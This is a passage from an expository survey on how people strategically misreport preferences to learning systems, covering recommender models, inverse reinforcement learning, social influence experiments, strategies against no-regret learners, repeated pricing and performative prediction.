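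Shirali reverses the order of moves in the other two models. Users first commit to a way of behaving, and the system then chooses its best response, using abundant data on how similar people behave. If the listener accepts the singer more than half the time, the system still gains more from playing the singer than from playing calm music, so the listener has to accept less often. If enough users share her wish, their habit of refusing shows up in the data, and the system plays calm music from the start, so she never has to refuse anything.

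If most people want the singer, the system plays the singer first, and she has to turn the song down to show that she is different. She then gets 0 in that round and 10 in every later round, whereas if she always accepts, she gets 8 in every round. With a discount factor of *d*, refusing is better when

10d/(1 − d) > 8/(1 − d),

which means that *d* must be above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as an effective planning horizon of 1/(1 − d), which here must exceed 5 rounds. In general, if the item she really wants is worth *b* and the tempting one *a*, the horizon must exceed

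b/(b − a).

A listener with a shorter horizon accepts every time, and the system keeps playing the singer. If the singer were worth 9.5, the listener would need a horizon of more than 20 rounds. So she has to plan furthest ahead when the two options are close in value, which is also when she loses least from each wrong song.

Shirali then adds a small button that the listener can press, with slight effort, to show that she doesn't want this kind of item. People who want the singer have no reason to press it, so a single press reveals which kind of user she is, and she no longer has to refuse the song outright to make this clear. She still has to accept the singer slightly less than half the time, or the system would learn what she wants and play the singer anyway. But the first round is now worth almost 4 to her instead of 0, minus the effort of pressing. If that effort is negligible, the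 horizon she needs falls from 5 rounds to 3. If the effort offsets 1 unit of value, the horizon falls to 3.5, and if it offsets 4, the button no longer helps.

These numbers are based on the assumptions that the listener knows what each kind of music is worth to her and that the system has accurate information about how each type of user behaves. Shirali acknowledges that both are simplifications. The first seems especially hard to meet for someone whose behaviour is a poor guide to what she values.

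### When the learner expects a lesson

People also depart from their usual behaviour when they teach. Someone making coffee for herself does it efficiently, but if she is showing a robot how, she might stop to point out where the spare supplies are. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use this comparison in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to introduce a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the human's preferences, but only the human knows them. The robot learns about them by watching her.

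In one example, the human makes two office supplies while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose that a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If nobody were watching, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that starts out treating all preferences as equally likely would learn only that she prefers staples, and it would make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

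Making one of each is a misreport, yet it gives the robot a more accurate picture of her preferences. The horror fan, by contrast, improved her recommendations by giving the film service a false belief about her, and the minority users made their group look more extreme than it was. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) computed solutions to larger games of the first kind in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In those solutions, the human teaches, the robot interprets her actions as teaching, and she gets more of what she wants.

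This works only if the robot knows a good deal. Its set of possible preferences must include hers, which rules out the film service, since it has no model of someone who likes horror and a few spoofs. It must also know what she would have done if she had wanted something else. It can infer from one paperclip and one staple that she is nearly indifferent only if people with stronger preferences would have made two of a kind. And it must know whether she is teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their best pair of strategies assumes the human and robot can coordinate perfectly beforehand, and that a real system would have to manage without such coordination.

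Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it is worse to mistake a teacher for someone who is simply acting or to make the reverse mistake. In their example, a robot watches a person walk to a goal to infer whether it may walk on the grass. If she knows the grass is allowed, she always walks on it when she is teaching, but when she is just walking she uses the grass half the time and the pavement half the time. Suppose the robot starts out undecided and sees her on the pavement. A literal interpretation lowers the probability that grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3. A robot that expects teaching lowers it to zero, so if she was just walking, it may be certain that the grass is forbidden when it is allowed.

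Milli and Dragan prove that when a human and a robot share the same payoff, it is safer to design the robot to take her actions literally than to design it for a teacher. A literal robot is by definition the best possible partner for a literal human, so a robot designed for a teacher can do no better with her. A human switches to teaching a literal robot only if that works at least as well as acting literally. A literal robot with a teacher therefore does at least as well as a robot designed for a teacher does with a literal human. The proof does not cover Shirali's listener, because her system's aim differs from her own.

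Milli and Dragan also tested the two interpretations on data from 60 people who had moved through a grid where tiles of each of three colours could be safe or carry a penalty. Some played only for their own points, while others knew that a learner would see their moves and that its points would be added to theirs. The literal robot inferred the tile values more accurately from people who were just playing. It also did slightly better with people who were trying to teach, but that difference was not statistically significant. About 30% of the people trying to teach behaved more like the model of a literal player than the model of a teacher. This explains only part of the result, because in simulations with the same mixture, the robot that expected teaching was still right 90% of the time and outperformed the literal one. Real teachers evidently departed from the model in other ways too. Giving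 the robot a model that predicted their moves better did not improve its inferences, and Milli and Dragan suggest building simpler robots that people find easier to teach.

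## How do one person's early reports change what others report?

When people share an AI system that learns from their reports, one person's report can change what others report later. Others may see the report and copy it. It may remove options they would have reported on, and the options that remain may change their tastes. They may also suspect that the first person exaggerated, and exaggerate in return. Only some of these effects make later reports untruthful.

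### Following an earlier vote

*Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports an experiment on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. As each comment appeared, the researchers randomly gave it a false up-vote, gave it a false down-vote or left it alone. The Brazilian media review Observatório da Imprensa counts 4,049 false up-votes and 1,942 false down-votes. The first reader to see a comment with a false up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up, and these comments ended with scores 25% higher than those left alone.

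The false down-votes had no such lasting effect. According to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, they attracted further down-votes but even more up-votes from readers correcting them. The comments ended with slightly higher scores than the untouched ones, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports little evidence that false votes simply attracted a different kind of voter. The same groups of users gave a different proportion of up-votes after a false vote, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion. If these readers were not trying to steer the site, their votes were not misreports. But we can't tell from a vote whether a reader came to like the comment or just went along with the score.

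Going along with earlier reports can be rational. Suppose an office is choosing between two caterers, one better than the other. Each employee tastes a sample, which gives the right impression two times in three, and then votes publicly for the caterer she thinks is better. The first votes for the one she preferred. If the second has the opposite impression, the evidence is balanced, and we can assume she votes for her own favourite.

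If the first two votes agree, the odds are 4 to 1 that they are right. A third employee's opposite impression only reduces the odds to 2 to 1, so she votes with the others. Nobody can learn anything about her own sample from her vote, so the fourth employee is in the same position, as is everyone after. Economists call this an *information cascade*. The first two votes are both wrong with probability 1/9 and both right with probability 4/9. Otherwise they disagree and cancel out, and the process starts again, so the office ends up with the worse caterer one time in five.

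Now suppose the first voter always backs the worse caterer, because his cousin owns it, and everyone takes his vote as honest. The second voter agrees with him a third of the time, which starts a cascade. The rest of the time the two votes cancel. The chance of ending up with the worse caterer is now

1/3 + (2/3 × 1/5) = 47%.

Everyone after him gives a sincere best guess, but their guesses add no new evidence once the cascade starts. A learner that treats a hundred of these votes as independent will be almost certain of a conclusion that rests on very few impressions. If the ballot had asked people which sample they preferred, and they had answered that question, his lie would have counted as one vote in a hundred.

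### How far crowds correct themselves

Real people copy others less than they should by this calculation. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) reanalysed six experiments in which people saw others favouring an inferior option. In one, which had the same structure as the caterer example, 20 or 40 people took turns guessing which of two urns a coloured ball came from. They gave earlier guesses too little weight for a mistake to persist. In Solomon Asch's experiments on judging the length of lines, 37% of answers matched the majority's wrong answer when the majority was unanimous, but only 9% did when one person had already given the right answer.

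A wrong majority lasts only if it produces an equal or larger majority among the people who choose next. In van de Rijt's example, 15% of people would pick option A on their own, but 95% of the first group happen to pick it. If the next group gives equal weight to its own taste and the first group's choices, 55% pick A. If the two groups are the same size, A's overall share then falls to 75%.

The correction can be slow. By the same arithmetic, A loses its overall majority only with the seventh group, and its share is still about 24% after a hundred groups. A learner that acts on the running total would favour the wrong option for the first six groups, even though the crowd began correcting itself with the second.

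In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) ran an online market that showed 12,207 participants how often others had downloaded each of 48 songs by unknown bands. The researchers inverted the counts, so that the least popular song appeared the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became partly real. The very best songs eventually recovered, but people downloaded fewer songs overall.

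When van de Rijt compared the songs whose counts had been swapped, he found that the better ones had made up much of the lost ground and still seemed to be gaining when the experiment ended. He then ran a longer experiment of his own, and the better option eventually took a stable lead in every trial. The effect of swapping the counts therefore faded, but only after it had influenced thousands of choices.

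The news site and the music market both showed a number that people could follow. Many recommenders show no such number, or show it less prominently, and influence users mainly through what they offer. This difference matters because van de Rijt's argument requires unpopular options to stay as easy to reach as popular ones.

### Options that others never see

Recommenders often break that condition. *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* notes that systems commonly use download or follower counts to make later recommendations, so an option that starts badly also becomes harder to find.

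The greedy music player from earlier is the extreme case. Suppose a whole building shares the player, and one listener's early skip removes folk from it. Of the next hundred listeners, 60 would finish a jazz track and 80 would finish a folk track. The player offers them all jazz and records 60 completions. Every report is honest and the estimate for jazz is correct, but the wrong majority lasts even if the listeners judge independently, because none of them can choose folk or report on it.

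Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, found a milder version of this effect in data from a similar music market with 14,000 users. Earlier downloads affected which songs listeners sampled, but not whether they downloaded a song after sampling it. Listeners apparently made their own judgments of the songs they heard.

If that is right, much of the distortion comes from counting downloads without counting listens. Suppose one song has 300 listeners and 60 downloads, and another has 50 listeners and 20 downloads. The second has fewer downloads, but 40% of its listeners downloaded it, compared with 20% for the first. A learner that compared these rates would be much harder to mislead with early downloads, as long as it kept offering both songs. In *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, Abeliuk,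 Berbeglia and colleagues likewise conclude from an experiment that social influence does not inherently make success unpredictable.

### Tastes that change with exposure

People may also come to like what they keep hearing. Suppose one of the building's residents rates jazz 4 out of 10 when the player drops folk, and each week of jazz closes a tenth of the remaining gap between her liking and 10. After ten weeks she rates it 7.9. This rating is as truthful as her first because her preference θₜ has also changed.

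The learner then gets more and more evidence for an estimate that began with someone else's skip. The opposite could also happen if she grows tired of jazz. Neither the news site nor the music market tracked individual tastes through weeks of exposure, so we can't tell from them how strong this effect is. Even if she reports her new taste honestly, whether the learner should give it as much weight as her old one is still a moral question.

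### Exaggerating in reply

Reports become false when people respond to one another's exaggeration. In the shared office, Ana, Ben and Chloe want 2, 6 and 7, and the controller uses the mean of their reports. Each person's best report is three times their ideal setting minus the sum of the other two reports, or the nearest value on the 0 to 10 dial. When one person raises their report by one, the best report for each of the others therefore falls by one, within the dial's limits.

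Ben's best report was 9 when the other two were honest. If Chloe claims 10, it drops to 6, his true ideal, because her exaggeration already raises the result as much as he wants. If Ana then claims 0, Ben's best report rises to 8. One person's exaggeration makes people on the same side more honest and people on the other side less honest, at least until they reach the end of the dial.

Ben may exaggerate just because he expects Ana to report 0. But if he reports 8 and she honestly reports 2, the mean is 6.7, while an honest 6 would have given him exactly what he wanted. So mistaken suspicion can produce a false report even when nobody on the other side has exaggerated. Using the median instead of the mean avoids this in a single round.

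### Misreporting now to be believed later

Exaggerators can also make honest people misreport in the opposite direction. Stephen Morris (2001) analysed this in *Political Correctness*, using the example of a social scientist who advises a policymaker on affirmative action. She isn't racist, but she has concluded that the policy is bad. A racist adviser would also oppose it, so if she gives her honest opinion, the policymaker may think she is racist and ignore her later advice.

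The same problem can arise in a music service that gives more weight to reviewers it trusts. Suppose half of its reviewers are promoters who praise everything, and half are honest and judge a song correctly 80% of the time. Good and bad songs are equally common, and the service eventually learns which is which. If a reviewer praises a song that turns out to be good, the probability that she is honest becomes

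0.8/(0.8 + 1) = 44%.

The probability that she is honest started at 50%, and it falls even if the song she praised turns out to be good. If the song turns out to be bad, the probability drops to 17%. If she had criticised the song, it would have risen to 100%, because promoters never criticise.

A reviewer who cares about later songs therefore has a reason to criticise one she likes. Promoters have the same reason, and once they criticise songs too, criticism no longer proves that a reviewer is honest. Morris shows that when both kinds of adviser behave strategically and future decisions matter enough compared with the present one, early advice conveys no information, even from an adviser who wants exactly what the decision-maker wants. The motive to misreport depends on the learner keeping a record of each person's reliability. A service that pooled anonymous ratings wouldn't create this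 motive, but it also couldn't give promoters less weight.

### Rating for other people's benefit

People can also coordinate their misreports to help others. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, majority users overrate niche items for this purpose, and Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata work out when this succeeds. Their recommender measures the strength of each pattern in its table of ratings (the pattern's *singular value*) and discards any pattern at or below a cut-off.

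Suppose 25 popular books have 100 fans each, and each fan rates her favourite 1 and everything else 0. A niche book has 16 fans who do the same. In this table, a pattern's strength is the square root of the number of fans, so it is 10 for each popular book and 4 for the niche one. With a cut-off of 5, the recommender discards the niche book's pattern.

Now four fans of each popular book, 100 people in all, also give the niche book a rating of 0.5. The weakest pattern then has a strength of about 6.3, so the recommender keeps it. The niche book's 16 fans get their book, and the 100 people still get their own favourites because they rated those higher.

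The paper gives conditions that guarantee this result. The added rating η must be lower than the rating that any majority user gives her favourite, or the recommender might start offering the niche book to the wrong people. The campaign must also satisfy

α² < min(σ², η²C + m) − ηV√n,

where α is the cut-off, σ the strength of the weakest popular pattern, C the number of participants, m the sum of the squared ratings the niche book already has, n the number of popular books, and V the highest total rating that participants give to any one popular book. In the example, the left side is 25 and the right side is 41 − 10 = 31.

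V penalises a campaign whose members all have the same taste. If all 100 participants were fans of one popular book, the weakest pattern would have a strength of only 3.5, so the recommender would discard it. The participants' ratings would make the niche book look like something fans of the popular book also read.

When the conditions hold, some users get better recommendations and nobody gets worse ones. This comparison leaves out the effort of rating books one doesn't care for. Participants also need a rough idea of other people's tastes and the cut-off, although the paper proves that the method tolerates some error in these estimates.

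Fedorova and colleagues then simulated a campaign against a language model they had trained to recommend young-adult books, using data on 85,238 users of the book site Goodreads. The model picked two of four books for each reader, and before the campaign it usually chose popular books over niche ones. The researchers then edited the training data so that 80% of the readers of popular books also added one of ten niche books to their shelves, along with older work by the same group of authors.

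After retraining, the model recommended Edwidge Danticat's book to 14 of the 15 test readers who had shelved it, up from 1. For K.A. Holt, the number rose from 15 to 25 out of 26. Overall accuracy changed by no more than 0.2%. These effects are large, but so was the campaign, and each author had between 10 and 26 test readers. The counts for individual authors include only readers who wanted the book, so a model that recommended the ten books to everyone would also score well on them. Overall accuracy might barely fall in that case, because these books would seldom appear among the options of readers who did not want them.

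The simulation can't show how common such behaviour is, because nobody in it chose to take part. In May 2025 the same researchers surveyed 100 Americans who use recommendation platforms. Twenty had deliberately interacted with content to affect what other people were shown, and twenty had deliberately avoided interacting with content for the same reason. Some had done both, so the two groups included 32 people in total. Sixteen of those who interacted mentioned promoting sources they liked or supported, which isn't necessarily misreporting if they enjoyed the content anyway. Eight of those who held back wanted to keep content they considered harmful away from others. One had avoided liking or commenting on a sensational news post on Facebook to avoid spreading misinformation.

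## What can a patient reporter gain from a system that learns only from the past?

Someone who reports to the same system hundreds of times can plan a sequence of reports in advance. How much she can gain depends on how the system learns, and game theorists have worked this out for a large family of learning rules. In their models, the learner picks an option in each round while the other player makes a move, and both receive a payoff. When the learner is a recommender, the other player's move is a report, and the learner's payoff is the score its designers built it to maximise, such as the number of thumbs-ups.

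### Learning without regret

A learner's *regret* is how much more it would have earned by choosing the single best option in every round. If a music player earns 60 thumbs-ups in 100 rounds and always playing jazz would have earned 70, its regret is 10, or 0.1 per round. A *no-regret* learner is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on, whatever the other player does.

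In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) describes several learners of this kind. One of them, *exponential weights*, gives each option a weight that grows by a fixed percentage for every point the option earns or would have earned. It picks options at random in proportion to their weights. With ten options and 10,000 rounds, a well-tuned version has a regret of at most about 3% of the highest possible payoff per round. The learner must choose randomly because anyone who can predict its next choice can make that choice the wrong one every time.

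Regret compares the learner's options on the reports it actually received, even though a reporter who was steering the learner would have sent different reports if the learner had behaved differently. A learner can therefore have zero regret even when its record is full of misreports.

### Holding one mix of moves

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, ask how much a player can earn against a no-regret learner if she knows that it is one and knows its payoffs. Their benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*, the most she can get by committing to a strategy first and letting the other side make its best response. Her strategy may be a mix, such as playing one move 30% of the time and another 70%.

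They prove that she can secure almost this much per round against any no-regret learner. She simply plays her best mix in every round. One option is then the learner's best response throughout, and each round it spends on a worse option adds to its regret, so it can do this in only a vanishing share of rounds. If two options are tied against her ideal mix, she shades the mix slightly to make the one she prefers strictly better, and so falls a little short of the full value. (The proof assumes that none of the learner's options is redundant, in the sense that some alternative always does at least as well.)

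### Changing course halfway

A patient reporter can do much better against some learners by changing her moves over time. Deng and colleagues prove this for *mean-based* learners, which rarely pick an option whose total payoff so far is clearly lower than the best option's. Exponential weights and several other popular methods are mean-based.

Their example is a game in which the player chooses Top or Bottom and the learner chooses Left, Middle or Right. In each cell below, the first number is the player's payoff and the second is the learner's. (The 0.1 stands in for a very small number in the original.)

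| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The player would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if she plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, which gives her −2. If she plays Bottom half the time or less, Right gives her at most 0 on average, and Left always gives her 0. Her Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

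Suppose she plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner that always picks the option with the highest total so far. During the first half the learner picks Left, and the totals reach 50 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. When she switches to Bottom, Left loses its lead within 50 rounds. Middle is now the best response, but its total is −450, so the learner picks Right. Middle's total takes the remaining 450 rounds to reach 0, and she earns 2 in each of them. She earns 900 overall, or 0.9 per round.

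She played Top and Bottom equally often over the 1,000 rounds. If she had shuffled them, the learner could have picked Right throughout, and her gains and losses would have cancelled out. Instead, she played all the Tops first, while the learner was picking Left, so she lost nothing on them.

The learner has no regret about any of this. Its own payoffs add up to 0, and no single option would have earned more.

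### A stronger guarantee

*Swap regret* shows the mistake by comparing each option with the alternatives over only the rounds in which the learner picked that option. In the example, the learner picked Right in 450 rounds, and Middle would have earned 450 more points in those rounds. A *no-swap-regret* learner has swap regret per round that shrinks towards zero.

Deng and colleagues prove that no sequence of moves against such a learner earns more than the Stackelberg value per round, apart from an amount that vanishes over time. In the rounds where the learner picks Right, the player's moves form some mix, and Right must be close to the best response to that mix, or the learner would have swap regret. The player could therefore have got about the same average by committing to that mix, so her average in those rounds can't be much above the Stackelberg value. The same holds for every other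 option.

With only two options, an ordinary no-regret learner already meets this standard, because replacing Right with Left wherever the learner picked Right means playing Left in every round, which ordinary regret already covers. The Stackelberg value is also the limit against any no-regret learner when the two payoffs always add up to the same number, because anything extra for the player is then a loss for the learner. But *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) shows how a player in such a game can collect the learner's small remaining regret by exploiting its specific update rule.

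Hartline explains how to build a no-swap-regret learner by running a separate no-regret learner for each option. When the system moves from Left to Right, the learner for Right starts with almost no history, so it soon learns that Middle is better.

The guarantee takes longer to become useful as the number of options grows. By Hartline's bounds, ten options need about ten times as many rounds for the same regret. Even a small remaining regret can give the other player a large gain if the learner loses little by choosing the wrong option. In one of Hartline's examples, the Stackelberg value is 0 and the learner loses at most 0.01 per round by picking the wrong option. A swap regret of only 0.005 is then enough to give the other player 0.5 per round. Hartline notes that games with private information or several stages need stronger conditions than no swap regret. Preference reports usually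 involve private information, since the system is trying to find out what only the reporter knows.

The guarantee also doesn't make truthful reporting the best strategy. It limits what the reporter can gain by varying her reports over time, but the Stackelberg strategy may require a report that is false in the same way every time.

### Two firms and one report each

In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) show that a user can gain from a single false report, even though his software agent tries to satisfy the preferences he reports. In their model, each user tells his agent what he wants, and the agents, which are no-regret learners, then play a game against one another many times. Advertisers do something similar when they enter their details on a website that bids for them.

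One of their examples has two firms that sell the same product. If they produce quantities q₁ and q₂, the price is 1 − q₁ − q₂. Making one unit costs each firm 1/2. Each firm reports a cost to its agent once, at the start, and the agents then choose quantities in every round. If the reported costs are x₁ and x₂, and both firms stay in the market, the first agent's average quantity settles at

q₁ = (1 + x₂ − 2x₁)/3,

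and the second agent's at the same expression with x₁ and x₂ exchanged. The firms' actual profits still depend on the true cost of 1/2.

| Reported costs | Quantities | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 and 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 and 1/50 |

If the first firm reports 3/8, its agent produces more than it should. This would cut the firm's profit from 1/36 to 1/48 if the rival's output stayed at 1/6. But the rival's agent keeps seeing a lower price and learns to produce less, and once its output has fallen to 1/8, the first firm earns 1/32. The first firm's own agent would never have found this strategy, because a no-regret learner compares its options against what the others did and ignores how they will react, but the user can anticipate that reaction. The 1/32 is the firm's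 Stackelberg value, the profit it would make if it could commit to a quantity before its rival chose one.

The second firm can reason the same way. Each firm's best report is 1/2 minus a quarter of the other's report, so when both report 2/5, each report is the best response to the other. Each agent now produces too much while pushing the other to cut back, and total output rises from 1/3 to 2/5. Customers pay a lower price, and each firm earns 1/50, 28% less than if both had been honest. Neither firm can do better by changing its report alone, because a firm that went back to reporting 1/2 would earn only about 0.018.

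The opening report has such a large effect because the agents take it as given. In the shared office, later reports could dilute an early one, but here the opening report sets the agent's goal for every round. The other agent's learning then spreads the report's effect through the rest of the market.

Misreporting doesn't always leave everyone worse off. Kolumbus and Nisan find that if one of two firms has low enough costs, it can misreport to drive the other out of the market and earn more than if both reported honestly. In another class of games, users have reasons to misreport, but when both do, they get the same payoffs as if they had been honest. In a third example, both users gain from misreporting.

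A companion paper on auctions reports that when agents of this kind bid repeatedly in second-price auctions, users have reasons to misstate their values to their own agents. This is surprising because a person bidding directly in one such auction has no reason to lie. In first-price auctions, where the winner pays her own bid, users prefer to tell their agents the truth.

### A buyer who refuses bargains

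A buyer can mislead a seller by refusing to buy. In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) study a seller who offers the same buyer one item per round, at a price she can accept or reject. This happens in online advertising, where one advertiser may be the only bidder for thousands of slots a day.

Suppose each item is worth 1 to the buyer, but she rejects every price above 0.1. A no-regret seller will learn to charge about 0.1. He will have no regret in the usual sense, because higher prices would have earned nothing given her recorded behaviour. A no-swap-regret seller would do no better, since her behaviour never changes and 0.1 is the best response to it.

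Amin and colleagues therefore define *strategic regret* as the revenue the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer, minus the seller's actual revenue. They assume that the seller announces his algorithm in advance, and that the buyer then chooses the responses that suit her best over all the rounds. The buyer discounts later rounds, but the seller does not.

A simple algorithm shows why patience matters. A seller offers one item in each of 100 rounds and charges 0.8 for the first ten. If the buyer accepts any of those ten offers, he keeps charging 0.8 until the end. If she rejects them all, he charges 0.2 from then on. A buyer who values each item at 1 and doesn't discount future gains gets 100 × 0.2 = 20 by always accepting. If she rejects the first ten offers and accepts the rest, she gets 90 × 0.8 = 72.

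With a discount factor below about 0.87, she would accept from the start, because the bargains come too late to make up for the test. If the test lasted 50 rounds, she would need a discount factor above about 0.98 to make rejecting worthwhile. So a long test does two jobs, as Amin and colleagues point out about one of their own algorithms: it gives the seller better estimates and makes lying more expensive. (Delaying updates can protect a system for a similar reason.)

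If the buyer is as patient as the seller, this stops working. She doesn't care when she gets her items, so his algorithm offers her a menu of 100 items at 0.8 each or 90 items at 0.2 each. He can make the second offer unattractive only by extending the test to 75 rounds, which leaves 25 cheap items. But then a buyer who really values the items at 0.5 buys nothing during those 75 rounds. The seller could have offered the same menu before learning anything about her.

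Amin and colleagues use this idea to prove a general lower bound on the seller's strategic regret. They treat any repeated pricing algorithm as a single sale in which the buyer's whole plan of responses is her bid. In such a sale, a seller who doesn't know her value can't capture all of it. For every algorithm, the seller's strategic regret against some buyer is at least a twelfth of her *horizon*, the sum of her discount weights over all the rounds. If an item is worth at most 1 and she doesn't discount, his regret over 1,200 rounds is at least 100. With a discount factor of 0.9, her horizon is never more than 10, so the lower bound stays below 1 however long they trade. Amin and colleagues also give algorithms whose strategic regret per round shrinks to zero when buyers are sufficiently impatient.

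### What the reporter has to know

These results assume a lot about the person reporting, especially that she understands the learner. Amin's buyer knows the seller's algorithm. Deng's player can know less, because the same plan works against every mean-based learner, but she must know the learner's payoffs to work out when it will switch actions.

A reporter who doesn't know the learner's payoffs may not reach even the Stackelberg value. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) constructs two games that look the same to her because they differ only in those payoffs. Whatever plan she follows, some no-regret learner keeps her well short of the Stackelberg value in one of the games, round after round. The learner can keep its regret low while responding in ways that don't reveal its payoffs.

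A patient reporter can succeed if she knows something about how the learner updates. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the learner has two options and always shifts towards the one that would have done better against her last move. She can try different mixes of moves, see which way the learner shifts, and narrow down the point where its best response changes. She then commits to a mix a little on the safe side of that point. A listener does a rough version of this test when she clicks "like" on one jazz track to see how much more jazz the system recommends.

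The test may take a very long time. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) describes a game in which the number of rounds needed to find the Stackelberg strategy grows exponentially with the number of moves if the learner is mean-based. The number of rounds grows far more slowly against no-swap-regret learners, so they are easier to steer towards the Stackelberg value, even though they are harder to exploit beyond it.

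With complete knowledge, she can use a computer to find the best fixed mix of moves quickly, but *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) proves that finding the best full sequence of moves against a given learner is computationally hard. People are more likely to pick one false profile and stick to it. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) models such a person, who already prefers sustainable options but can imitate someone with other preferences to change the incentives a regulator offers. The model limits how complicated the person's planning can be and accounts for what they lose by imitating someone else.

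The pricing result assumes that the seller would use an honest answer to charge the buyer more, so it applies more naturally to a shop that personalises its discounts than to a music player designed only to please its listener. All these models also assume that one person's moves have a large effect on the learner's payoffs. That is realistic for a personal learner, but in a shared system with millions of users, only a large group acting together could have the same influence.

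The gain also depends on the kind of report. In Deng and colleagues' game, the player gained by switching because her moves affected her payoff directly, as sitting through a song does, but pressing a button usually has no such effect. Suppose she cares only about which option the learner picks, and each option is the best response to some mix of button presses. She can then get her favourite in nearly every round by keeping to a mix that makes it the best response, and a more elaborate sequence can't improve on that.

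The halfway switch also relies on a learner that gives old rounds as much weight as new ones. If the learner in the example used a fixed learning rate of 0.3, Middle would overtake Right after two rounds of Bottom, and the player would earn the payoff of 2 once instead of 450 times. But a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate is predictable, so it has no guarantee of low regret against an opponent trying to hurt it.

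## Does an early distortion last once the system is retrained?

Developers of large systems retrain them regularly, fitting a new model to recent reports and discarding the old one. An early misreport may still influence the new model after it has dropped out of the data, because the people who supply the recent reports have been using a system that the misreport helped to shape, which may affect their answers.

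Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of such loops. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

### A model that shapes its own data

The theory starts from a *distribution map*, D. For each possible model m, D(m) is the distribution of data that people produce while m is in use. For a music service, D(m) is the distribution of ratings it would collect if it ran on m. To retrain, developers find the model that best fits D(m), deploy it, and collect data again.

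A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data its own use produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower error when each is tested on the data its own use produces.

The stable model and the optimal model can differ. In a version of Perdomo and colleagues' biased-coin example, a service predicts that a listener will like a jazz track with probability 1/2 + m and a folk track with probability 1/2 − m. Her tastes shift slightly toward the predictions, so her actual probabilities are 0.7 + 0.2m for jazz and 0.3 − 0.2m for folk. The stable model has m = 0.25. It predicts that she will like 75% of jazz tracks, and she does. The optimal model has m = 1/3, so it predicts 83% when she likes only 77%. It still has a slightly lower mean squared error, 0.183 instead of 0.188, because the stronger prediction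 makes her tastes more predictable. Ordinary retraining does not find the optimal model, because it fits the latest data without accounting for how the next model will change them.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining approaches a single stable model from any starting point if

ε < γ/β.

The three quantities have the following meanings for preference reports:

- **Sensitivity, ε.** If the model moves by one unit, the distribution of reports moves by at most ε. The distance between two distributions is the average amount by which reports would have to shift to turn one into the other.
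- **Smoothness, β.** This limits how quickly the slope of the error can change when the model or the reports change slightly.
- **Strong convexity, γ.** This is the least curvature that the error can have. When it is large, a small change in the reports can't move the best-fitting model far.

If the service fits an average by squared error, β and γ are equal and the condition becomes ε < 1, so people's reports must move less than the model does. Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

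Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any of the conditions is missing. Suppose a player's setting runs from −1 (only folk) to 1 (only jazz), and listeners report slight boredom with whichever genre dominates. If the player minimises reported boredom and its error is linear in the setting, it always chooses an extreme. It will switch between all jazz and all folk forever, however slight the boredom.

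### A push that fades

Suppose a shared service keeps a single estimate, on a scale from 0 to 10, of how much its users like jazz. At each retraining it sets the estimate to the average of the latest reports, which is always 2 plus half the previous estimate. The table compares a service that starts at 0 with one that early exaggerators have pushed to 10.

| Retrainings so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
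|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| Start at 10 | 10 | 7 | 5.5 | 4.75 | 4.38 |

Both approach 4, the only stable value. The sensitivity is 1/2, so each retraining halves whatever is left of the early push.

A distortion that fades still affects people in the meantime. In the second row, the estimate exceeds 4 by 6, then 3, then 1.5, and so on, which adds up to 12 over all rounds. Each point of the original push adds two points in total. If reports followed nine-tenths of the estimate instead of half, each point would add ten. These totals are separate from the weight of a single report within one learner, because here the later reports also change. Someone who benefits in every round may have good reason to exaggerate even though the effect will fade.

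Retraining also does not remove the system's continuing influence on the reports. People would report 2 on average if the system's estimate were 0, but they report 4 at the stable estimate. This may be because they have come to like jazz more or because they are going along with the service, and the stable value is the same in either case.

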